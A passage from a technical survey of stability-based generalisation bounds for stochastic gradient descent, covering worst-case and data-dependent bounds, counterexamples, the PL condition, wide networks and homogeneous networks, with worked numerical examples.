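2c(1 + 1/(βc)) · e^(βc) · L² · T^(βc) / n

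for any batch size and any order of the examples chosen without looking at the data. They do not assume a bounded loss. Without a waiting period the exponent of T is βc instead of βc/(βc + 1), and in the β = 1 example the bound is 0.156, about eleven times the bound for SGD.

### Can the rate be improved?

Zhang and colleagues published a sharper bound for SGD. Write a = βc, so that the step size is a/(βt). For L-Lipschitz, β-smooth losses, sampling with replacement and T > n, their theorem is

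ε ≤ 16L² · T^a / n^(1+a).

This bound does not require a bounded loss. In the β = 1 example it gives 0.005 instead of 0.014. Ignoring constants, it is tighter than the 2016 bound whenever T^(a/(1+a)) is below n.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a lower bound of T^a/(6n^(1+a)), for a below 0.1, T > n and step sizes of a/(0.99βt). As in their convex construction, the changed example pushes the two runs in opposite directions along a direction v. In the convex case the loss is flat along v and later steps preserve the distance between the runs, but here it has curvature −β, so later steps increase the distance. They note that the result is not directly comparable with the 2016 theorem, because this loss is a quadratic with no lower limit and is neither bounded nor Lipschitz.

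The upper bound does not hold as stated, although the two bounds appear to match. The proof in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 preprint groups runs by the step t at which SGD first draws the changed example, and assigns each group an average final distance of at most (T/t)^a · 2L/n. That limit applies to the average over all runs that have not drawn the changed example by step t, most of which draw it much later. Runs that draw it at step t separate immediately by up to 2aL/(βt), which is far larger than 2L/n when t is small.

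The loss 1 + cos w gives a counterexample. All the examples the two datasets share have this loss, while the changed example has the loss 1 − sin w in one dataset and 1 + sin w in the other. Both runs start at w = 0, the peak of 1 + cos w, and use step size 0.5/t at step t. Neither run moves until SGD draws the changed example. If that happens at step t, the runs move to 0.5/t and −0.5/t and then go down opposite sides of the peak. The loss at the test point is 2 + 2 sin(w/2), which is 1-Lipschitz and lies between 0 and 4.

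- If SGD first draws the changed example at step 10, the runs end near 2.4 and −2.4 after 100,000 steps, and their test losses differ by about 3.7.
- If it first draws the changed example at step 100, the difference is about 0.3.

Averaged over all runs with n = 10,000, the difference is about 0.02, four times the claimed limit of 0.005. Draws in the first twenty steps alone contribute 0.007.

On this example, with losses between 0 and 4, Lemma 3.11 with the best t₀ gives a bound of 0.022, only slightly above the true value. More generally, drawing the changed example within roughly the first T^(a/(1+a)) steps can separate the runs by an amount that does not shrink with n. The probability of drawing it that early is about T^(a/(1+a))/n. The 2016 bound therefore has the best possible order in the worst case, as long as T^(a/(1+a)) is below n.

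The generalisation gap can be smaller than the uniform stability constant. Nikolakakis and colleagues bound the gap itself from below for β-smooth losses that need not be Lipschitz. With step sizes c/(βt) and c ≤ 1, the worst-case gap is at least ((T + 1)^(log(1+c)) − 1)/(2n) for every batch size and every order chosen without looking at the data. In the β = 1 example, this lower bound is 0.005. They left open the case of losses that are also Lipschitz.

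### Constant step sizes

Hardt and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with constant step sizes, which Theorem 3.12 does not cover. Their method still gives a bound in this case, but a weak one. With L = β = 1, a step size of 0.01 and one epoch of 10,000 examples, the bound is smallest at t₀ = 9,609, which leaves the last 391 steps for the distance to grow. Its value there is 0.97, almost all of which is the probability that SGD has drawn the changed example by step t₀.

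Zhang and colleagues proved that smoothness alone cannot give a good bound here. For some β-smooth losses and a constant step size, the stability after T > n steps is at least e^(aT/2)/n², where a is a constant that depends on the step size and the curvature. With a = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the lower bound is about 5 × 10¹³ after one epoch. It can be this large because the loss is again an unbounded quadratic.

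A bounded loss caps the bound's value but does not make the bound useful. In the cosine example with a constant step size of 0.01, the two runs reach opposite valleys about 800 steps after SGD first draws the changed example. The average difference in test loss is about 2.4 out of a possible 4 after one epoch of 10,000 examples, and nearly 4 after ten epochs. Increasing n does not reduce these values if the number of epochs stays the same.

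Any useful bound for constant steps therefore needs more information than L, β and the range of the loss. The cosine example has 9,999 identical training examples and starts exactly on a peak, which would not happen in practice. Later work tries to exclude such cases by using the actual data distribution, adding conditions on the loss or adding noise to the updates.

### The cost of steps that shrink as 1/t

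Theorem 3.12 guarantees a small generalisation gap only for step sizes that may be too small to train the model. Step sizes of 0.5/t add up to about 6 after 100,000 steps and about 12 after 10 billion. If L = 1, the parameters cannot move further from their starting point than this sum. A constant step size of 0.01 allows a distance of 1,000 in 100,000 steps.

The usual convergence guarantee is also weak for such steps. SGD on a non-convex loss may end in a poor local minimum, so theorists usually measure optimisation error by the gradient of the empirical risk, which is zero at any minimum. On average, step t lowers the empirical risk by at least αₜ‖∇R_S(wₜ)‖² − ½βL²αₜ². If losses lie between 0 and 1, the total decrease is at most 1. Adding up the steps and dividing by their total size gives

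average of ‖∇R_S(wₜ)‖² ≤ (1 + ½βL² Σ αₜ²) / Σ αₜ,

where the average weights each step by its size. With αₜ = c/t, the numerator stays bounded and the denominator grows as c log T, so the guaranteed optimisation error falls only as 1/log T. Lei (2023), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, raises this as an objection to the theorem.

The table shows both guarantees for L = β = 1, c = 0.5 and n = 10,000.

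| Epochs | Steps | Stability bound | Guaranteed average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 0.0065 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10⁵ | 0.014 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 10⁶ | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁰ | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The last two columns show that extra training gains little. Going from ten epochs to a million only halves the guaranteed squared gradient, while the stability bound rises from 0.014 to 0.65. A constant step size of 0.0045 guarantees an average squared gradient of at most 0.0045 after only ten epochs. The two columns measure different things, so adding them would not give a bound on test loss.

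A smaller c makes the stability bound useful for larger β but limits training. With β = 20 and c = 0.025, the stability bound after ten epochs is 0.002 instead of 3.9. The step sizes then add up to only 0.3, and the guaranteed upper bound on the squared gradient is 3.3, which is uninformative because the squared gradient cannot exceed L² = 1. Katende's example of a single ReLU unit required a β of about 500. With c = 0.001, which keeps βc at 0.5, the step sizes would add up to 0.012.

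Lei shows that the resulting bound for performance on new data shrinks no faster than 1/log n. The stability bound is informative only if T is at most of order n^((βc+1)/(βc)), so log T is at most a constant times log n. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100 million examples at best halves the bound for new data.

Lei's alternative uses only the first part of the 2016 argument. SGD's output does not depend on examples it never draws, so its stability is at most proportional to the probability of drawing the changed example, which is at most T/n. Lei extends this to differences between gradients and bounds the gradient of the population risk. With a constant step size of order n^(−1/3) and about n^(2/3) steps, the expected length of this gradient is of order n^(−1/6).

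For 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, this means a step size of 0.046, about 464 steps and a bound of 0.22 on the gradient length. SGD uses less than 5% of the data, and halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples. Lei acknowledges that the standard single-pass analysis gives a better rate without a stability argument, and leaves the case of more than n steps open.

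## Stability measured on the actual data distribution

The bounds of Hardt and colleagues depend on the step sizes, T, n, L and β, but not on the data. They are therefore the same for CIFAR-10 with true or random labels, although the generalisation gaps differ greatly. They also have to hold for highly unusual cases such as the cosine example.

The linear loss −Lzw, where each example z is +1 or −1, shows how loose the worst-case bound can be. With L = 1, n = 10,000 and a step size of 0.01, the bound after ten epochs is 0.2 for any data. The generalisation gap is 0.1 if the examples are fair coin flips, but only 0.004 if 99% of them are +1, because training sets then differ much less from one another.

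Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the worst dataset with an average. Let S be a training set drawn from a distribution D, let z be one more draw, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with its i-th example replaced by z. SGD started at w₁ is on-average stable with parameter ε(D, w₁) if, for every position i,

E[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z) ] ≤ ε(D, w₁).

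The expectation is over S, z and the random choices of SGD. This ε still bounds the expected generalisation gap, and it can depend on the data distribution and the starting point w₁, as long as w₁ does not depend on S.

### One pass on a convex loss

Kuzborskij and Lampert analyse a single pass over a shuffled training set, so SGD uses the changed example at most once. At that step, each run moves by the step size αₜ times the length of its own gradient, and as in the 2016 convex proof, the distance between the two runs does not grow afterwards. The average final distance is therefore at most (2/n) Σ αₜ E‖∇f(wₜ; zₜ)‖, where zₜ is the example at step t.

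The 2016 proof replaces every gradient length with L. In a single pass, however, zₜ is new to SGD, so its gradient equals the gradient of the population risk plus noise that averages zero. Let σ² bound the variance of this noise, and let R* be the lowest population risk. Long gradients lower the population risk quickly, and it cannot fall by more than R(w₁) − R*. This limits the sum:

Σ αₜ E‖∇f(wₜ; zₜ)‖ ≤ 2√( Σ αₜ · (R(w₁) − R* + ½βσ² Σ αₜ²) ) + σ Σ αₜ.

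Multiplying by 2L/n gives the stability bound. The table shows this bound for L = β = 1, a step size of 0.01 and one epoch of 10,000 examples, where the worst-case bound is 0.02.

| Initial excess risk | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0028 | 0.0048 | 0.013 |
| 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.0024 | 0.011 |

A good starting point improves the bound tenfold without noise but hardly at all when the noise level σ is 0.5. Kuzborskij and Lampert acknowledge that their bound does not improve on the 2016 bound when the noise term dominates.

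### Curvature at the starting point

Their Theorem 4 drops convexity. It covers losses between 0 and 1, step sizes c/t and, again, at most one pass:

ε(D, w₁) ≤ (1 + 1/(cγ))/n · (2cL²)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (E[R(A(S))] · T)^(cγ/(1+cγ)).

This is the bound of Hardt and colleagues' Theorem 3.12 with two changes. The expected population risk of the trained model now multiplies T, and γ replaces β. Here γ is not the strong convexity constant. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, it is the smaller of β and

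E‖∇²f(w₁; z)‖ + ρ(cσ + √(c(R(w₁) − R*))).

The Hessian ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, and its norm is the largest curvature in any direction. Moving w a distance d changes the Hessian by at most ρd, where ρ is a constant. The paper gives the loss of a network with sigmoid activations as a suitable example, but ReLU networks do not qualify because their gradients are discontinuous.

The proof changes the 2016 argument in three places.

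1. If SGD draws the changed example within the first t₀ steps, the 2016 proof assumes that the loss changes by 1. The change is at most the first model's loss on z, which averages E[R(A(S))] whenever the draw happens. The term t₀/n therefore becomes E[R(A(S))] · t₀/n.
2. On a shared example, the curvature between the two runs determines how much they separate. This is at most the curvature at w₁ plus ρ times the distance travelled from w₁, which the initial risk and the noise limit as in the convex case.
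3. The separation grows as the exponential of a sum of random curvatures. Replacing these with their averages requires c to be at most 1/(16β² ln² T).

The third step largely defeats the purpose of the theorem. With β = 1 and T = 10,000, c can be at most 0.00074, and the step sizes add up to about 0.007. Even with worst-case curvature at every update, the distance between the runs then grows by less than 1%, so a smaller γ can make almost no difference. A more careful version of the third step needs only c ≤ 1/(4β ln T), but this still limits worst-case growth to a factor of about 1.3.

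Within these limits, the bound even increases as γ decreases, which is the wrong direction. When cγ is close to zero, the bound is about 2L²/(γn), which is 0.0002 for γ = 1 and 0.002 for γ = 0.1. The cause is a loose approximation of a sum by an integral. Adding up the worst-case contributions directly gives about 0.0000015 at the same step sizes, without any information about the data. Flat starting regions may well make SGD more stable, but Theorem 4 does not establish this for step sizes at which curvature matters.

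The norm also doesn't depend on the sign of the curvature. It is the same at a minimum as at an equally curved maximum, although small gradient steps near a minimum bring two runs closer together.

Kuzborskij and Lampert compared the two bounds on MNIST, using a network with three convolutional layers and about 18,000 parameters. They estimated the constants from the largest gradients and Hessians during training, which gave L ≈ 79, β ≈ 1,692 and ρ ≈ 3,824. Their bound was about ten times tighter than the 2016 bound, and tighter still when they started from partly trained networks. But they used c = 0.001, which exceeds both the theorem's first limit, 1/β ≈ 0.0006, and its far stricter logarithmic limit, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 1,000 steps. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the plotted values, though they show how the formulas behave with realistic constants.

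Zhang and colleagues combined this analysis with their own sharper non-convex argument. Their Theorem 6 uses step sizes b/t and a constant ζ defined like γ:

ε ≤ 16L² T^(ζb) / (ζ n^(1+ζb)).

Its proof uses the same technique as their worst-case Theorem 5, which the cosine loss contradicts. That counterexample relies on two specially chosen datasets, so it does not refute the averaged version, but that version lacks a sound proof. Theorem 6 requires only b < 1, while the lemma behind it needs an upper bound on b similar to the one above. The lemma also comes from a single-pass analysis, although the improvement was meant for runs of more than n steps. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* still lists both data-dependent results under step sizes of order 1/t in a comparison.

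### Choosing where to start

If the starting point affects stability, one can compare several starting points before training. Kuzborskij and Lampert propose this for transfer learning, where the starting points are models trained on other tasks, and also for choosing among random initialisations.

For convex losses, the rule is to pick the candidate with the lowest empirical risk. With K candidates, the sampling error is of order √(log K / n), or about 0.015 for ten candidates and 10,000 examples. For non-convex losses, the rule also uses the average norm of the Hessian on the training examples. Repeated Hessian-vector products can estimate this norm without the full matrix, which would be far too large to compute for a deep network.

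They left experiments on this proposal to future work. The argument also has a gap, because replacing one training example can change which candidate is selected, while the stability theorems assume that w₁ is fixed. Screening the candidates on separate data would avoid this problem.

### Training losses in place of the Lipschitz constant

Lei and Ying measure the change in the parameters instead of the change in the loss. An algorithm is on-average model ε-stable, in the squared version of their definition, if

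(1/n) Σᵢ E‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² ≤ ε².

Kuzborskij and Lampert's convex bound still needs L to convert a parameter distance into a loss difference, even though σ and the initial risk replace L inside the distance. Lei and Ying instead use their limit of √(2β × loss) on the gradient length, and the relevant loss here is that of a model on one of its own training examples. The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most

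½βε² + ε√(2β E[R_S(A(S))]).

The same inequality limits how far each visit to the changed example separates the runs. For convex losses, step sizes of at most 2/β and any p > 0, this gives

ε² ≤ (8(1 + 1/p)β/n) Σ (1 + p/n)^(T−t) αₜ² E[R_S(wₜ)].

Choosing p = n/T keeps the power below e. The bound holds for several passes over the data and for sampling with replacement, without assuming bounded gradients.

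Suppose some parameters w* have zero loss on every example, and SGD starts a distance 1 from them with β = 1 and a step size of 0.5. Each step lowers the squared distance to w* by at least half the loss on the drawn example. The expected training losses therefore sum to at most 2, however long training lasts. After one epoch of 10,000 examples, ε² is at most 0.0022 and the averaged parameters have an empirical risk of at most 0.0002. The generalisation gap is at most 0.002, compared with a worst-case bound of 0.5 for L = 1.

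All of these quantities fall as 1/n, which explains the fast rate. The runs separate noticeably only if SGD draws the changed example while the loss is still high, and each early step draws it with probability 1/n. With noisy data, the loss never approaches zero, so later draws of that example keep pushing the runs apart and the excess risk returns to order 1/√n. Lei and Ying show that the bounds of Hardt and colleagues and of Kuzborskij and Lampert give 1/√n at best even without noise, because both contain a constant that does not shrink during training.

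For non-convex losses, Lei and Ying's recursion replaces L in the same way, but a step can multiply the distance by 1 + αβ, so small steps are still needed. The measure has become a common tool in convex problems. For example, *Learning Theory of the SVRG* (2026) uses it to get fast rates without Lipschitz losses for SVRG, a variant of SGD that reduces gradient noise.

### Linear models with almost no regularisation

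The data can also provide the curvature needed for stability. The squared loss on one example curves only along its input x, but the average loss over many examples curves in every direction the inputs span. SGD started at zero stays within this span.

Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues covers linear models with a penalty of order 1/n⁴. It assumes that inputs have length at most 1 and that the loss, as a function of the prediction w·x, has slope at most L and second derivative at least κ. Let ξ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ], which measures how much the inputs vary in their least varied direction. The theorem bounds on-average stability by 16L²/(ξκn) for any number of steps. The penalty matters only for rare training sets on which the loss has almost no curvature in some direction.

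This makes the bound depend on the dimension again. If the inputs span d directions, ξ is at most 1/d, so the bound is at least 16L²d/(κn). The theorem also requires n to be at least a constant times d/ξ², which is itself at least d³, or a million for d = 100.

For least squares on a bounded set of parameters, Lei and Ying avoid the tiny steps that this theorem requires. They use no penalty and step sizes 2/(λ(t + t₀)), where λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the sample average of xxᵀ. After about n steps, the parameter distance is of order 1/(λn). The method needs an estimate of λ, and its guarantee weakens as λ approaches zero.

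### Lower bounds on average stability

Zhang and colleagues ended their paper by asking for data-dependent lower bounds on average stability that would show whether the existing analysis is tight. Their own lower bounds concern the worst dataset, which may be rare.

On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so a lower bound on the gap is also a lower bound on on-average stability. For smooth, Lipschitz convex losses, Nikolakakis and colleagues proved a lower bound on the gap that is within a factor of four of the upper bound. Averaging over datasets therefore cannot improve the convex bound by more than that factor unless one also assumes something about the distribution.

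Vansover-Hager and colleagues describe a 2022 result for non-smooth convex losses in which one pass of SGD reaches the optimal population risk but has empirical risk of order α√T. With step size α = 1/√n and T = n steps, the empirical risk is of constant order, so the model does much worse on its training data than on new data. Average stability is therefore poor even though the population risk is optimal.

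Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that for noisy problems and a constant step size α, excess risk has a lower bound of order 1/(αT) + αT/n, which matches the stability-based upper bound. A training sample's average gradient differs from the population's by about 1/√n, always in the same direction for a given sample, so SGD drifts by about α/√n per step. Training for long enough therefore overfits on these problems.

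When one set of parameters fits every example, Lei and Ying's upper bound still contains a term αT/n², which for n = 10,000 and α = 0.5 reaches 1 after 20,000 epochs. The lower bound matches the upper bound only while αT is at most of order n. For longer training, the lower bound stays at order 1/n, or about 0.0001 in this example. Zhang, Teng and Zhang conjecture that the upper bound is too pessimistic and that longer training does no harm in this setting, supporting this with analyses of one-parameter problems and linear regression.

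None of these lower bounds involves the curvature at the starting point, so they don't settle whether γ is the right measure of difficulty for non-convex losses.

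## Assumptions on the loss that allow larger steps without convexity

The stability bounds for non-convex losses hold only for steps that shrink as 1/t, because a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between two runs by 1 + αβ. Averaging over datasets does not remove this factor. Several papers avoid it by assuming that training reaches a global minimum, that the loss of a very wide network is almost convex near its starting point, or that only the direction of the weights matters. Another option is to keep a general non-convex loss and bound the gap between gradients instead of the gap between losses.

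### Training that ends at a global minimum

A function F satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant μ > 0 on a region if every w in the region satisfies

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*),

where F* is the lowest value of F. (In this section μ is no longer the strength of weight decay.) Any point with zero gradient is then a global minimum. Strongly convex functions satisfy the condition, and so do some non-convex ones. For the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the left-hand side equals 2(w₁² + w₂²) times the loss, so μ = 1 works everywhere except within 0.71 of the origin. At the origin the gradient is zero but the loss is 1, so the condition fails there.

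Charles and Papailiopoulos, in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, compare the final parameters of two runs instead of following them step by step. Suppose the losses are L-Lipschitz and the empirical risk R_S satisfies the PL condition for every dataset S. Let w and w′ be the parameters trained on neighbouring datasets S and S′, and let u and u′ be the minimisers of R_S and R_S′ nearest to w and w′, respectively.

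1. The loss at any test point differs between w and w′ by at most L(‖w − u‖ + ‖u − u′‖ + ‖u′ − w′‖).
2. The PL condition implies that R_S(w) exceeds its minimum by at least (μ/2)‖w − u‖². If training stops within e of the minimum, ‖w − u‖ is at most √(2e/μ), and so is ‖u′ − w′‖.
3. The gradient of R_S′ is zero at u′. R_S differs from R_S′ in only one of n terms, so its gradient at u′ has length at most 2L/n.
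4. The PL condition also implies that the length of the gradient is at least μ times the distance to the nearest minimiser. Some minimiser of R_S therefore lies within 2L/(μn) of u′, and the theorem assumes that this minimiser is u.

Together these give

ε ≤ 2L²/(μn) + 2L√(2e/μ).

The step size does not appear in the bound, so a method may use any step size that brings it close enough to a global minimum. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the first term is 0.002, the same as for strongly convex losses. The second term is no larger than this only if e is at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. If β = 1 and the initial error is 1, full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches that error in about 160 steps, because each step removes at least a tenth of the remaining error. SGD with a constant step size generally stalls at an error proportional to the step size, so it needs a step size of order 1/n²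 and, up to a logarithmic factor, about n² steps.

Charles and Papailiopoulos count the steps that each method needs to reach an error of order L²/(μn), which is 0.001 here. At that accuracy the second term is 0.28 and falls only as 1/√n, so their counts are too low to give the 1/n rate.

Under the PL condition, full-batch gradient descent and SGD have the same stability once both have converged. The two-valley example, where full-batch gradient descent is unstable and SGD is not, violates the condition because the gradient is zero at a local maximum and at a poor local minimum.

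The assumption in step 4 holds if every dataset has a unique minimiser, but Charles and Papailiopoulos call it "extremely strict". In the two-weight network, for example, every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimiser. They can drop the assumption if they remove one example and measure only the change in the loss on that example. This loss equals n times the full empirical risk minus n − 1 times the risk without the example. The minimisers of these two risks each nearly minimise both, so the loss on the removed example is almost the same at each, however far apart they are. The resulting guarantee is weaker, and for losses between 0 and 1 in the same setting it limits the gap to 0.35 on 90% of training sets.

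### Why μ is small for networks that fit their data

Charles and Papailiopoulos prove the PL condition for two simple kinds of network. One is a single leaky ReLU unit, which has a small positive slope where the ReLU is flat. They assume only that the matrix of inputs has full rank, but this is enough only when there are at least as many weights as examples. For example, with one weight w, slopes of 1 and 0.1, and two examples (x = 1 with target 1, and x = −1 with target 0.5), the squared loss has a local minimum near w = −0.40, where it is about three times as high as at the best weight, 0.94.

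The other kind is a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. If the smallest singular value of every weight matrix is at least τ, μ is proportional to kτ^(2k−2) for k layers. For ten layers and τ = ½, this factor is 0.00004.

Any model that can fit its training set exactly faces a more general obstacle. Suppose the loss is non-negative and β-smooth, and w fits n − 1 examples perfectly but has loss q on the last one. The empirical risk is then q/n. Only the last example contributes to the gradient, whose squared length is at most 2βq/n². The PL condition requires βq/n² ≥ μq/n, so either q = 0 or n ≤ β/μ. Once n exceeds β/μ, every w that fits n − 1 examples must also fit the remaining one, which is impossible with noisy labels. On some datasets, μ can therefore be at most β/n, and the stability bound 2L²/(μn) is at least 2L²/β, however large n is.

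Nikolakakis, Haddadpour and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, raise a similar objection to an earlier PL bound. That bound requires an exact fit and β ≤ nμ/4, and they show that these conditions already force the population risk of the empirical minimiser to zero. Their own version drops both requirements and the Lipschitz assumption. If training reaches the minimum, it bounds the excess risk by

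(8β/(nμ))√(cr) + 16cβ²/(n²μ²),

where r is the expected minimum empirical risk and c is the expected sum of the empirical and population risks at the minimiser. With β = 1, μ = 0.1, n = 10,000, r = 0.1 and c = 0.21, this is 0.0012. They give it only as a remark, because in practice μ varies with the dataset. Without the PL condition, their non-convex theorem still needs steps of order 1/t.

Very wide networks satisfy the PL condition along the path of gradient descent, but more data does not improve the bound for them. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) point out in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* that β/μ for such networks grows as n/d, where d is the input dimension, so the n cancels.

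### Wide networks that are nearly convex

Richards and Kuzborskij use a different property of wide networks. They study a network with one hidden layer of m units, a smooth activation and fixed output weights of ±1/√m. Full-batch gradient descent trains the hidden weights on the squared loss ½(f − y)², where f is the network's prediction.

The Hessian of this loss is the sum of two terms. The first, the outer product of the gradient of f with itself, never has negative curvature. The second, the error f − y times the Hessian of f, is of order 1/√m because the output weights are small. The most negative curvature is therefore about −C/√m for some constant C, and a sufficiently small step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1 + αC/√m. With C = 1, m = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this distance grows by a factor of at most 2.7 over 1,000 steps. Smoothness alone, with β = 1, would allow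 a factor of 10⁴¹.

Their theorem allows a constant step size if m is at least of order (αT)⁵. The expected generalisation gap is then at most a constant times

(αT/n)(1 + αT/n) · E[ min_W ( R_S(W) + C′‖W − W₀‖²/(αT) ) ],

where W₀ is the starting point and C′ is another constant. The minimum is small if some network close to the starting point fits the data, and it also bounds the training loss.

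Suppose a network at distance 1 from W₀ fits 10,000 examples exactly. Ignoring constants, αT = 10 gives a gap of about 0.0001 and a training loss of at most 0.1, and requires 100,000 hidden units. Raising αT to 100 lowers the bound on the training loss to 0.01 but requires 10 billion units. Richards and Kuzborskij also cover noisy labels, where early stopping lets the population risk approach the noise level as n grows. Their proof does not extend to ReLU activations because it must bound the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

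Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extend the argument to deep networks with smooth activations and the logistic loss. Within a distance ρ of a random starting point, the Hessian of a network with k hidden layers is of order ρ^(3k)/√m, so the proof must also show that training stays nearby. If it does, and the step size is below about 1/(G² + ¼), where G is the Lipschitz constant of the network at the start,

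expected gap ≤ (2.2/n) · E[ Σ R_S(wₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the T training steps. As in Lei and Ying's convex bound, training losses replace the constant L. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 full-batch steps and an average training loss of 0.1, the bound is 0.022.

The width must again be very large, at least a constant times 4(6ρ)^(6k+4), where ρ is the distance from the start to weights with a low training loss. For ρ = 1, and taking the constant as 1, this is about 240 million units for one hidden layer and 5 × 10¹⁷ for three. G can also grow exponentially with depth, which makes the permitted step size very small. The experiments of Taheri and colleagues give the theory some support, since the distance travelled did not grow with width and sometimes shrank.

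Staying near the starting point can also be a disadvantage. The same paper studies the XOR problem, where the label depends on whether two of d input coordinates have the same sign. Previous guarantees for networks that stay near their starting point needed about d² examples and d² steps. A quadratic-activation network of constant width, trained with a very large step size, solves the problem with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and about log d steps. The proof of this result does not use stability.

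### Homogeneous networks

A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, and each layer adds 1 to H unless the network divides that layer's weights by their norm. Scaling the weights does not change the sign of the output, so the predicted class in a two-class problem depends only on the direction v = w/‖w‖.

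Ma, Sui and colleagues use this in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They measure the losses and the generalisation gap at v instead of w. For a label y of ±1 and output Φ, their loss is ℓ = max(0, −yΦ), which is also H-homogeneous. Its gradient at w is ‖w‖^(H−1) times its gradient at v, so one SGD step gives

w − α∇ℓ(w) = ‖w‖ · (v − α‖w‖^(H−2) ∇ℓ(v)).

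Their Lemma 1 states three consequences:

- The effective step size on the unit sphere is α̃ = α‖w‖^(H−2).
- The inner product w·∇ℓ(w) equals Hℓ(w).
- The squared norm of the weights changes by a factor of 1 + α̃²‖∇ℓ(v)‖² − 2Hα̃ℓ(v).

For small steps, the last term makes the weights shrink whenever the loss is positive. If H = 3 and the norm falls as 1/√t, a step size of order 1/√t has an effective size of order 1/t. The 2016 argument for 1/t steps then applies to the directions. The resulting bound is

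gap on the sphere ≤ (Lb)^(1/(a+1)) · (1 + 1/a) · T^(a/(a+1)) / n,

with a = (4c/s)(M + β/H) and b = (8c/(Hs))(L + κn). Here s is the lowest population risk on the sphere, M is the largest loss there, c ≥ 1 depends on the step sizes, and κ measures how far the loss is from being smooth. The number a plays the part that βc played in the 2016 bound. Since M is at least s, a is at least 4, so the exponent of T is at least 0.8.

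Ma and colleagues give a three-homogeneous example, (v₁² + 2v₂²)^(3/2), for which s = 1, M = 2.83, L = 8.49, β = 17 and κ = 0. With c = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.92 after one epoch and exceeds the largest possible loss after about three epochs.

The theorem also assumes that the training loss on the sphere never falls below s/2, which keeps the weights shrinking fast enough. This assumption is unavoidable because the population risk is at least s, so a training loss below s/2 means a generalisation gap larger than s/2. Networks trained for long enough often violate it by memorising noisy labels. Clean labels do not help either, because as s approaches zero, a grows without limit and the bound approaches T/n.

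The theorem is also harder to apply to ReLU networks, because the gradient of their loss can jump. The theorem allows this gradient to differ by up to κ from that of a smooth function, but κ must be at least half the size of any jump. More data does not shrink the jumps. With a constant κ, the bound tends to zero only if T/n does, so the guarantee no longer covers even one full epoch.

Larger steps are useful only if they also train the model better. Ma and colleagues prove that 1/√t steps can reduce the training loss as a power of T, while some 1/t schedules reduce it only as a power of log T. This result requires the PL condition on the sphere, with μ above 4H²M. They present an example as meeting the conditions of both their optimisation and generalisation results, but its μ is about 19.7 and its 4H²M is about 102, so it does not meet this requirement.

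In their experiments, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) trained on CIFAR-10 with 1/√t steps learned faster and reached higher test accuracy than one trained with 1/t steps. On a three-layer ReLU network, they also tried a step size proportional to 1/(t‖wₜ‖), which gives an effective step of order 1/t when H = 3. After a search over initial step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 10, it matched the training accuracy of 1/√t steps, and both did better than 1/t. This supports the idea that shrinking weights account for the difference. Neither experiment tests the stability bound, since neither compares runs on neighbouring datasets.

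### Bounding the gap between gradients

For a general non-convex loss, we can guarantee a small gradient of the empirical risk but not a low training loss. Lei therefore asks whether the gradient of the population risk is also small, which follows if the two gradients are close.

An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable in gradients if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′,

sup_z E_A‖∇f(A(S); z) − ∇f(A(S′); z)‖² ≤ ε².

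Lei proves that

E‖∇R(A(S)) − ∇R_S(A(S))‖ ≤ 4ε + √(V/n),

where V is the expected variance of the gradient on a new example. The second term is the sampling error of an average of n gradients, and it has no counterpart in the bound on the expected gap in loss. Differences in loss can be positive or negative and cancel on average over datasets, but lengths cannot. The 2016 proof, which swaps examples inside an expectation, therefore does not carry over directly.

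Lei bounds ε using the chance that SGD draws the changed example, which is at most T/n. In runs where it does, the squared difference between the two gradients averages at most 4L², so ε² is at most 4L²T/n. This argument does not depend on convexity or the step size.

The bound requires far fewer steps than examples because it treats every run that draws the changed example as if the two models were unrelated. After one epoch, 63% of runs have drawn it. With Lei's constants, the term 4ε equals 8L√(T/n). For L = 1 and the 464 steps that his rate suggests for 10,000 examples, the term is 1.7, although no gradient is longer than 1. Keeping the term to at most 0.1 would allow one step for 10,000 examples and 156 for a million.

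The rate improves under the strong growth condition, which requires the average squared gradient norm on single examples to be at most a constant times the squared gradient norm of the empirical risk. Wherever the gradient of the empirical risk is zero, the gradient on every example must therefore also be zero, as happens when a model fits every example. Under this condition, a constant step size and about √n steps give a population gradient of order n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/6).

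However, a small gradient does not guarantee a low loss. In the cosine example, the gradient is zero at the starting point, where the loss is highest.

### Heavy-tailed gradients

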